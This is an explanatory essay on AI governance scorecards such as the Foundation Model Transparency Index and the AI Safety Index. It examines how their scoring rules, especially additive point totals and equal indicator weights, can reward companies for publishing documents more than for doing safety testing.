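# How scoring rules in AI governance scorecards can reward disclosure over risk reduction

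## What AI governance scorecards measure

An AI governance scorecard is a published comparison that scores or grades AI companies on their governance or safety practices. One of the earliest, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, appeared in October 2023, and several others have followed. Each scorecard has a rubric, the written rules for what raters score, what earns credit and how the credits combine into a total. Rubrics differ enough that the same company can do well under one and badly under another.

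Raters work mostly from documents that the companies write themselves, so a company might gain more from writing about safety than from making its models safer. Whether it does depends on the scoring rules and may differ between scorecards. Some publishers wrote their rules with this risk in mind, and the transparency index is designed to measure disclosure.

### Who publishes scorecards and who reads them

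The publishers are nonprofits, university researchers and, in one case, a single person. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety policies using the method in Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley produce the transparency index, whose third edition is Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025) lists actions companies could take to improve safety, with public information on what each is doing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, followed up on sixteen companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to adopt safety policies. eWeek's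 *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also mentions an April 2026 risk-management assessment from UC Berkeley.

Stelling and colleagues expect several kinds of reader. Regulators can check policies against the law, investors can judge their exposure to AI risk, businesses that build on the models can look for liabilities they might inherit, and campaigners can press for rules where voluntary efforts are weak. Journalists also report the results to the public. When the July 2026 Safety Index came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed the companies' grades and noted which had moved up or down. Scores also reach lawmakers and the companies being scored. Wan and colleagues report that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements drew on the first edition of their index, and that companies developed internal transparency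 processes for the second.

### Why the evidence is mostly company documents

These publishers are not regulators and cannot compel companies to disclose information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Its index leaves out some important measures, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), because companies rarely publish them.

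Scorecard teams can ask companies for information directly, but many do not provide it. Five of nine companies answered the institute's 2026 survey. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to submit reports, or 30%, down from 74% the year before. The index team compiled reports for six more companies from public sources.

The Safety Index also includes results from outside safety benchmarks and reports by investigative journalists. In December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that compares how models behave when they act as autonomous agents, without relying on companies' claims. Because the tracker assesses models, it cannot replace a scorecard that covers who in a company has the power to stop a release.

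The safety framework matters most to raters. It is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. A typical framework identifies a way a model could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A typical framework also commits the company to testing its models against the threshold and to adding security and safeguards if a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve frameworks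 also include conditions for halting deployment.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Company lawyers therefore have reasons to keep the framework vague, although policy staff have reasons to make it look complete to score well on a scorecard.

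### Disclosure, practice and outcome

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The company's disclosure is the statement in its framework that it tests every model for this risk before release. Its practice is running those tests, in which staff give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with planning the work. The results worry the staff, so they add safeguards. The outcome is that the released model gives a would-be attacker less help than it would have without them, and this is the only one of the three that makes anyone safer.

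A company's published safety commitments, its testing and the safety of the models it releases don't always go together. A company can publish a commitment to test its models and then skip the tests. It can test carefully but publish little, perhaps because detailed commitments expose it to lawsuits. Or it can publish the commitment, run the tests and still release a dangerous model, because it set its threshold so high that no test result would trigger a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect that last case, since it checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

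Some rubrics are designed to keep the levels apart. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the domain on risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, "not stated commitments", and the domain on current harms covers outcomes such as benchmark performance and resistance to attack. This is an improvement on grading promises, but the evidence about a company's practices often still comes from its own disclosures. For example, raters usually learn whether a company ran its bioweapons tests from the company's account of them.

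### How rubrics turn evidence into a score

An indicator, which some scorecards call a criterion, is a single item in a rubric. One indicator in the transparency index is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. A company gets a point for publishing them and none otherwise.

An indicator's weight is how much it counts towards the total. If running bioweapons tests has a weight of 3 and publishing a test schedule has a weight of 1, full marks for the tests add three times as much to the total as full marks for the schedule.

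The rules for combining indicators matter as much as the indicators. For example, a company with an excellent published plan for testing its models for bioweapons risk, but no sign that anyone has run the tests, could score well under one rubric and poorly under another.

An additive rubric takes a sum or weighted average of item scores, so a high score on one item can offset a low score on another. With scores *s* and weights *w*, the weighted average is (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ). With equal weights, a company that scores 100% for its plan and 0% for its tests gets a total of 50%, the same as a company that scores 50% for both.

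In a holistic rubric, a rater reads all the evidence and gives one overall judgement without fixed weights. Two raters can therefore grade the same company differently. If the company has a plan that nobody carries out, one rater might give it an F because they think such a plan is worth very little, while another might give it a C because they see the plan as a serious first step.

A threshold rubric requires a minimum on specified items for a given grade, whatever the score on other items. For example, the rule might be that no company gets above a D without evidence that it has run the tests it planned. A company that has published only a plan would then get a D at best, and a longer or better plan would not raise its grade. These grade thresholds are unrelated to the capability thresholds in safety frameworks.

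Scorecards often mix these designs. In the Safety Index, experts judge each domain holistically, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute then combines the domains additively by averaging the results.

| Scorecard | Publisher | Evidence used | Indicators | Method of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Wan and colleagues, a team from several universities | Reports by the companies, or public information that the team collects | 100 | One point per indicator, summed |
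| SaferAI framework ratings | Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI | Published safety frameworks only | 65 | Score of 0–100% per indicator, then a weighted average |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Public documents, benchmarks, news reports and a company survey | 37 | Expert grades for six domains, then an average |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Public information | Criteria in categories | Weights by importance, percentage total |

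### Validity and Goodhart's law

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its readers take it to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of an AI model that answers 430 of 500 test questions correctly. Few people care about those particular questions, but they read the score as a sign of something they cannot see directly, such as whether the model is safe to deploy. Readers of a scorecard make the same kind of inference, from a few dozen indicators to how a company handles risk.

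The same score can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another, depending on how it is read. A transparency index is a valid measure of disclosure. Outsiders need information before they can judge anything else, and a company that publishes more of it deserves a higher transparency score. That score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a safety score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) warns against this mistake. In its example, a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while a developer that pays $20 without disclosing it earns nothing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeats the warning.

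Warnings in a scorecard's methods section often don't reach coverage of its results. When SaferAI released ratings of companies' frameworks in July 2025, Semafor's headline was *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), although the raters had examined policies. SaferAI's own scale invites this reading by describing a perfect score as exemplary "implementation", even though the score is based on policy documents. Stein-Perlman, announcing AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site had so many numbers.

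The problem gets worse over time because of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before anyone scores safety documents, a detailed account of bioweapons testing may be a decent sign of a careful company, because few others would bother to write one. Once the account earns points, careless companies have a reason to write one too, and the sign loses its value even if every account is truthful. Even a score meant to measure only transparency can become less accurate this way. Bommasani and colleagues warned that developers might add minor information on the easiest indicators, raising their scores without becoming meaningfully more transparent.

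ESG ratings are similar to AI governance scorecards. They score a company's environmental, social and governance record, mainly for investors, and the raters rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a factory's emissions are easier to measure than the chance of an AI catastrophe. But ESG ratings have existed for much longer, and researchers have compared them with what companies did afterward.

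### What it would mean to reward volume

Critics who complain that scorecards reward volume conflate three ways a company can disclose more. It can publish more documents, such as a framework, a report on a new model and a research paper that all describe the same bioweapons test. It can publish longer documents, with six pages on that test when one would be enough. Or it can mention more topics, adding cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control to a framework that used to cover only biology.

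Scoring rules respond differently to the number of documents a company publishes, their length and the range of topics they cover. Where each indicator can earn a single point, a second document repeating the same fact adds nothing, but a new topic may earn a new point. An earlier SaferAI rating used all public material. Stelling and colleagues used only frameworks, partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones. That restriction doesn't control for length or range. Range is the hardest to judge, because a company that tests for four dangers is doing more than a company that tests for one, but mentioning a danger without an accompanying test, safeguard or decision only adds text.

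Showing that a rubric rewards volume over substance requires evidence that more text raises the score when the substance stays the same, and that better or worse substance changes the score too little. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which raters score edited frameworks without knowing about the edits. Some edits would add only text, by doubling a framework's length without adding a commitment or by inserting a paragraph that names a new danger but no measures to address it. Others would keep the length but weaken the content, by changing "we will test before release" to "we may test as appropriate" or by setting the capability threshold too high to be reached. The case would be strong if the padded version scored higher and the weakened version scored no lower. If padding did not raise the score and the weaker promise lowered it, the charge would fail for that rubric, at least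 as far as the wording goes.

A correlation between word counts and scores would be weak evidence that a scorecard rewards disclosure over risk reduction, since companies that do more safety work also have more to write about. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the scores of companies that behave similarly but publish very different amounts, or from finding a company whose score rose between two editions after it published more, while its testing and safeguards stayed the same. Such a rise is a fault in a safety score, but it may be what the publisher of a transparency score wants, provided the new text gives outsiders information they did not have.

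## One point per disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is simpler to score than the other AI scorecards, since a company's score is the number of yes-or-no indicators it satisfies out of 100. The team scores each company on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. The index has had three editions, long enough for companies to learn the rules and for the team to change them.

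### How a company gets its score

The team begins with a set of indicators, each with a definition and notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

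The next step is to gather evidence. In 2023, researchers searched the web for information the companies had published. For the 2024 edition, as described in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to write reports with an answer for each indicator. These reports could include facts the companies had never published. For the 2025 edition, the team used both methods, and an AI agent helped them search for information on companies that sent no report.

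Two members of the team then score every answer separately. With 13 companies and 100 indicators, that meant 1,300 decisions in 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Because most answers earned nothing at this stage, two people handing out the same share of points at random would have agreed about 57% of the time. The much higher actual rate measures only consistency, and it suggests that the written criteria are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way.

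The companies then see their scores and can object. In 2025 they had a week to send a first reply, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. The average company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, gained 19. The final average score was about 41, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage. Some of the gain corrects mistakes by the scorers and some reflects new information, and the average doesn't separate the two.

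The team adds up the points without weights, so a topic with more indicators counts for more. In 2025, 20 indicators covered training data, nine covered computing power, five covered the model's risks, and five covered the safeguards built into the model. A company could therefore score 90 without earning any points for risks or built-in safeguards.

### Why the fall in 2025 is hard to read

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Scorer agreement | Average score | Top score |
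|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Index team | 85.2% | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 85.3% | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; index team for six | 89.4% | 41 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest edition, in which the average score was 17 points lower than in 2024. That drop doesn't by itself show a decline in transparency, because the two averages measure different things. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Another 55 were new, and the team produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

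The set of companies also changed. Five developers from the 2024 edition, which had averaged about 63, are missing from the 2025 one. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49, so the change of companies accounts for roughly 11 of the 17 points lost overall.

Fewer companies wrote their own reports as well. Anthropic and Mistral did so in 2024 but not in 2025, and both scored lower. The other seven returning companies wrote reports both times, and their average fell only from 56 to 54, even though the rubric had become stricter. Individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, a start-up that sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The median of the seven fell from 56 to 41, so the typical company did worse.

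The best evidence of a real decline is a fact that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the energy it used for training in 2024, but disclosed neither in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Meta still named the type of chip it trained on but no longer said how many it used. Each comparison covers the same company and question, but usually a newer model. Sometimes the change of model fully explains the lost point. Mistral, for example, lost its point for open weights because its 2025 flagship, unlike its 2024 one, was not free to download.

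No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues is the journal version of the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues expect scores for training data to rise in the next edition because the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use. Such a rise would be a gain in transparency, but readers could learn little from it about how open the companies are by choice.

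### What earns a point

Under the 2023 and 2024 rules, some points were very easy to earn. One required only a "clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues concede that a description as broad as "text generation" was not useful, since it fits any language model. For the 2025 edition, they asked which capabilities the company had specifically optimized for during post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. Seven of the 13 companies gave such a list. Scores for the capability indicators as a group fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, partly because no company satisfied a new indicator on how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to judge it.

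Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they scored leniently in the first two editions, usually rounding half-points up and giving companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also gave points to companies that explicitly said they did not share a piece of information. Companies could even earn a point by admitting a failure. OpenAI's score rose by one point between 2023 and 2024, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its detector for AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. This implied that OpenAI could not detect text written by GPT-4. The point was fair in a transparency index because readers learned something, but in a safety index it would have been a point for lacking a safeguard.

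By 2025, companies could no longer earn points by openly refusing to disclose, at least for computing power. Google wrote a full paragraph on why it would not publish how much computing power it had used, citing trade secrets and security. It earned only one of the nine compute points, for naming its provider, which suggests that the index does not simply reward longer answers. Several companies now write this sort of explanation where they used to write nothing. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators.

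A company that rents its computing power may not know how much energy its training used, because the cloud provider has the figures. Under a rule the team added in 2025, the company still gets the point if it says so and names the provider. The team also generally gives the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the company is clear about what the contract requires.

This rule is fairer to small developers, who would otherwise lose points for facts they don't have. But it also lets a company earn the point for energy use while outsiders can't find out how much energy it used. Something similar seems to have happened with usage data. Writer scored 100% on those indicators, one of which covers the amount of usage, although Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on it. Writer and IBM had both explained that they lack key information from the business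 customers that deploy their models.

Easy disclosures also earn as many points as hard ones. In 2025, nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered while developing their models. Four had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its tests. Each of these disclosures earns one point, although listing risks takes far less work than testing for them. Similarly, eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in post-training, three published evidence on how well those safeguards worked, and none published a test that outsiders could repeat.

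Still, the index separates companies that test from companies that only make lists, because lists alone don't earn the other points. The points for testing reward conduct as well as disclosure, since a company has to run a test before it can honestly publish the results.

### How much of a score is effort

The 2024 edition comes close to an experiment because the team scored three companies on the same models as in 2023. AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75 in about six months, while Meta's score rose by 6 points and OpenAI's by 1. The data and energy used to train a model cannot change afterwards, so AI21 Labs can only have gained points on those indicators by disclosing more.

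In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for about half of their points.

Much of this information was useful. The company Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. Other scores could be raised with a single sentence. The average score for data labour (the people who write and label training examples) rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies in the new edition said that they used no outside workers. Companies also added details that earned no points, such as some companies' assurances that they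 paid more than the local minimum wage, which did not meet the criteria.

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that left the work to the index's researchers averaged 25. One reason is that a company can include unpublished facts in its own report, such as a chart of the teams that build the model, while outside researchers can only find what is already public. Among the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, 59% earned points only in company-written reports.

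Companies that write their own reports may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something public, such as open weights or a log of changes to the model, so who wrote the report should make no difference. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. That gap is smaller than the one in the total scores, which suggests that both explanations are true, but six indicators are too few to tell how much each contributes.

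Companies have also had more help with their answers. The 2025 reporting template included example disclosures for the first time, and the team encouraged companies to answer each question in full instead of linking to other documents. As a result, answers grew longer. Wan and colleagues found that the longer answers addressed each indicator's requirements more directly, and that almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the examples. A common format makes companies easier to compare, but it also means a high score partly reflects skill at filling in the form.

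### IBM's 95 and the frontier developers

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. The companies with the most capable models scored far lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and xAI at 14. (Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic 43 in one place, but only 46 fits the published average.) A reader who mistook the index for a safety ranking would conclude that IBM handles AI risk about twice as well as Anthropic.

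The breakdown by topic doesn't support that reading.

| Group of indicators, 2025 | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Model risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Safeguards for products and developers using the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
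| Total score out of 100 | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 |

IBM earned all 34 points for the inputs to its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned at most three each. At least 31 points of IBM's 49-point lead over Anthropic therefore come from disclosures about subjects like data sources, chips and cost. IBM was the only company to say where it had licensed training data, and one of only two to publish what its model cost to build (about $10 million). This information is valuable to customers, copyright holders and researchers, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could use the model to make a weapon. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI earned the same number of points for built-in safeguards.

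IBM also lacks a safety framework, which most other AI scorecards check for first. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not IBM. According to METR, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

IBM might dispute how much this matters. It signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the following February it described its governance framework as aligned with their core objectives (IBM, 2025). IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* adds that the management system for its Granite models is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work in general. Certification does not commit a company to stop at a particular level of danger. A framework for catastrophic risks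 may also be less urgent for IBM, since a $10 million model is small next to the leading ones.

IBM has the point for disclosing risk thresholds, although it has no published framework on METR's list. The index team defines these thresholds as the levels at which a company considers a risk unacceptable, high enough to need extra checks, or low enough for normal use. The definition does not require the risks to be catastrophic, so a company can satisfy it with thresholds for ordinary harms. The risk-testing section of IBM's report, for instance, gives scores for problems such as discrimination, explicit content and leaks of personal data. xAI has a published framework on METR's list but did not get the index's point for risk thresholds.

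IBM's 95 is still a fair score for disclosure. The frontier developers' middling scores are also informative, because these developers have the most dangerous models and outsiders have the most to gain from knowing about them.

### EleutherAI's critique

The first edition drew a long rebuttal within the month, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). EleutherAI, a research group that builds openly released models, hosts a revised version. Lambert and three co-authors acknowledged that they had a stake in the matter. They had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought the model deserved a much higher score.

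Their broadest complaint was that giving companies a single score encourages them to optimize it. They called the index mostly a "pay-to-win game" in which a company hires staff to write something about every item, whether or not it is useful, and large companies win because they can afford the staff. Effort does raise scores, and one company that declined to take part in 2025 said its team was too busy to prepare a report. But the richest companies have not won. Google, Amazon and Meta all wrote their own reports in 2025 and scored 41, 39 and 31, well below the start-ups Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Both start-ups sell mainly to businesses, as IBM does, and business customers have reasons to ask what is in a model before they build on it. Customer demand seems to explain the top of the ranking better than staff size does.

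The critics also thought the index gave too many points for things that are easy to document. They compared a developer that writes fifty pages on the harm its model might do to a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent. The comparison is a little unfair, because outsiders can learn something about a company's decisions from a list of the risks it considered.

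Their better example was GPT-4, which received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it was built. The 2025 changes largely answer this objection. Under the stricter indicators, OpenAI's o3 model scored zero on basic information about the model. The team now also requires published code and prompts before it accepts that outsiders could reproduce a company's tests.

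The third main objection concerned open data and open weights, which many researchers regard as the core of transparency because anyone who has them can check a developer's claims. By EleutherAI's count, open data and weights together were worth three of the index's 100 points. (The version Lambert first posted missed the point for open weights, and the revised version corrects this.) The index team replied in private correspondence that releasing weights helps a developer earn six points. The critics checked the scores and found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had five of the six.

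Little has changed in the 2025 edition, which gives one point each for open weights, outside access to the training data, and code for training and running the model. Wan and colleagues defend the underlying distinction between transparency, meaning public access to information, and openness, meaning public access to the model's weights. The scores show why someone might separate the two. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their weights but averaged about 30 points because they said little about their data, their testing or the use of their models, while Writer kept its weights closed and scored 72. But the distinction doesn't justify giving open weights the same value as published terms of use, which every company already has.

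Several smaller criticisms no longer apply. The critics said that developers who rent computing power could not know their energy use, and the 2025 rule on information held by others addresses this. They wanted the index to report how much scores changed after companies objected, and Wan and colleagues now do so. They also argued that research projects like BLOOM-Z lost points for lacking the policies of a commercial service, but the 2025 edition covers only companies.

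Bommasani and colleagues had acknowledged other weaknesses themselves. Yes-or-no scoring left no room for "not applicable", which several companies had requested. Companies chose their own flagship model in 2024, so a company could have picked the one it had documented best. In 2025 they still chose, but in consultation with the index team. Bommasani and colleagues also repeated their earlier warning about gaming, but EleutherAI had already complained that the first edition listed such dangers without avoiding any of them. A warning in the limitations section doesn't change what a company gains by answering the easy questions first.

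The equal weights remain a problem for readers who care more about some disclosures than others. They can ignore the total and look up the individual answers that the team publishes for every company.

The critics' objection about verification is harder to answer. They argued that without the weights and the data, outsiders have to take many of a company's claims on trust. The index's scorers decide whether a statement meets the criteria for a point, but their published procedure doesn't include checking whether the statement is true. A company that understated its energy use would get the same point as one that reported it accurately.

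## Why adding up points favours documents over safety work

The transparency index gives one point for listing risks and one for testing against them, although the tests cost far more. Any additive rubric, including one meant to measure safety, can give equal points for work that differs this much in cost. A company with limited money that wants a high score will start with the points that cost least to earn, and those are usually for writing documents rather than for safety work.

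### Points per dollar

An additive score is *S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the company's score on item *i*, from 0 to 1, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. If it costs *c*ᵢ dollars to raise item *i* from 0 to 1, each dollar spent on it adds *w*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ to the total. A company that cares only about its score starts with the item where this ratio is highest, spends until it has full marks there, then moves to the item with the next-highest ratio.

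Suppose a rubric weights documents at 0.7 and externally verified safety practice at 0.3. Full marks for documents cost a company $1 million in staff time, and full marks for practice cost $10 million, because the company has to run trials and build safeguards. (The prices are invented, but the gap between them is plausible.) Spending $1 million on documents then adds 0.7 to the total, while spending it on practice adds 0.03. If the company has $2 million and spends half on each, it scores 1.0 for documents and 0.1 for practice, for a weighted total of 0.73.

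We'll call this company A. Company B focuses less on the rubric and scores 0.5 on documents and 0.6 on practice. At the same prices, B spends $6.5 million, more than three times as much as A, and its total score is 0.53.

Giving practice more weight would help, but changing companies' incentives takes a much larger weight than correcting the ranking. With equal weights, the two companies tie at 0.55, and B leads if practice counts for more than half of the total. But a company deciding where to spend its first dollar would still choose documents unless practice had more than ten times their weight, or about 91% of the total. A publisher who adjusts the weights only until the ranking looks right may therefore leave companies with the same reason to spend on documents first.

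A company doesn't have to be cynical to favour documents over safety work. A policy team with the rubric and a deadline will probably do the documents first. Besides costing money, safety tests can delay a release or produce results that the company would rather not have.

### How a good score hides a bad one

Researchers who study indices call it compensation when a high score in a sum offsets a low one. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the weights in such a sum are exchange rates between scores, although people usually read them as measures of importance. With weights of 0.7 for documents and 0.3 for practice, a company can let its practice score fall by 0.7 and make up the loss by raising its documents score by 0.3. A publisher who chose 0.3 to show that practice matters may not have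 noticed that the weights also allow this trade.

Other ways of combining scores make it harder for a high score in one area to offset a low score in another. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a very low score pulls down the total. For A, the total is 1.0^0.7 × 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50. A publisher could also use the lowest score as the total, or require a minimum score on practice.

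| Rule | Company A (documents 1.0, practice 0.1) | Company B (documents 0.5, practice 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| At least 0.5 required on practice | Fails | Passes |

A scores higher than B under the weighted sum and lower under the other three rules, but only narrowly lower under the geometric mean. If A raised its practice score from 0.10 to 0.12, it would overtake B under this rule, even though its practice score would still be only a fifth of B's. The logarithm of a geometric mean is a weighted sum of logarithms, so high scores on some items can still compensate for low scores on others, but on a logarithmic scale. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make this point about power means, the family of averages that includes the geometric mean.

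The OECD gives an example of two countries with four indicators each. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Their ordinary averages are both 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If each country improves its second indicator by one unit, the geometric mean rises by 19% for the uneven country and 4% for the even one. Under the geometric mean, the uneven country therefore has a strong reason to work on its weaknesses. As the OECD notes, it also has a reason to lobby for the ordinary average. An AI company with good documents and little testing would have the same reason.

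The rules also change how much safety work a company is willing to pay for. Suppose a company starts from zero, isn't required to spend a set budget, and values a perfect total at $20 million for its reputation, with lower totals worth proportionally less. Under the weighted sum, full marks for documents cost $1 million and are worth $14 million. Full marks for practice would cost $10 million and be worth only $6 million, so the company does no safety work. Under the geometric mean, a practice score of zero makes the total zero, and the company does best with full marks for documents and a practice score of about 0.48. Under the minimum rule, the company gets full marks on both, since that costs $11 million and is worth $20 million.

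Strict rules can also backfire. If a perfect total were worth only $10 million to the company, then under the minimum rule it would do nothing, not even publish the documents, because the $11 million cost would exceed the benefit. Under the geometric mean, it would still spend enough to earn a practice score of about 0.18.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known index to make this change is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries on life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with their geometric mean. The old formula treated them as perfect substitutes (VoxEU, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*), so a country could make up for short lives with enough income. A UNDP research paper, *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez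 and Villar, 2010), proposed the same switch.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keep the arithmetic mean only for the education score, which averages the years of school that children can expect and the years that adults have had. UNDP deliberately lets a high value on one measure fully offset a low value on the other, because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but want to get every child into school.

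Benin, for example, scores 0.578 for children's schooling and 0.213 for adults', which average to 0.396. The geometric mean of that average, 0.628 for health and 0.550 for income gives an index value of 0.515. A plain average of the three dimensions would have given 0.525, so the geometric mean lowers Benin's result by only 0.01. It doesn't take into account the much wider gap between the two schooling scores, because UNDP has already averaged them.

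An AI scorecard that multiplied its domain scores could have the same weakness. If the risk assessment domain averages a company's testing plan with its actual tests, a good plan can make up for missing tests before the domain scores are multiplied. Multiplying every indicator instead would be impractical for yes-or-no items, since a single zero would make the total zero. UNDP has the same problem in a version of the index that adjusts for inequality, where it adds a year to everyone's schooling because the geometric mean doesn't allow zeros.

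The economist Martin Ravallion argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, and that most users wouldn't realise this. The formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. Other critics complained that the change made Africa look worse. In NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defender of the change replied that people should judge a formula by its principles, not by which countries move down the table.

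That reply is fair, and it would apply equally to an AI company that dropped in the rankings after a rule change. But Ravallion's objection would also apply to AI scorecards. Under the geometric mean, the relative value of gains on two items depends on a company's current scores, so few readers would guess it from weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For A, a small gain in practice is worth about four times as much as the same gain in documents. For B, which is weaker on documents, a small gain in documents is worth nearly three times as much as the same gain in practice.

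### How splitting a topic gives it more weight

The OECD warns that giving every indicator equal points can still unbalance an index, because topics with more indicators get more weight. The weights in the example of A and B could arise without anyone choosing them, if seven of a rubric's ten equal indicators happened to concern documents.

If a scorecard has five topics, with one equally weighted indicator for each, the safety framework counts for 20% of the total. The publisher might then split that indicator into six to cover frameworks more thoroughly, giving points if the framework exists, has a date, names a responsible executive, lists the risks it covers, sets a review schedule and records past changes. The scorecard would now have ten indicators, and the framework would count for 60%. A single document can satisfy all six framework indicators, so the topic's share of the total triples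 while the company's costs hardly rise.

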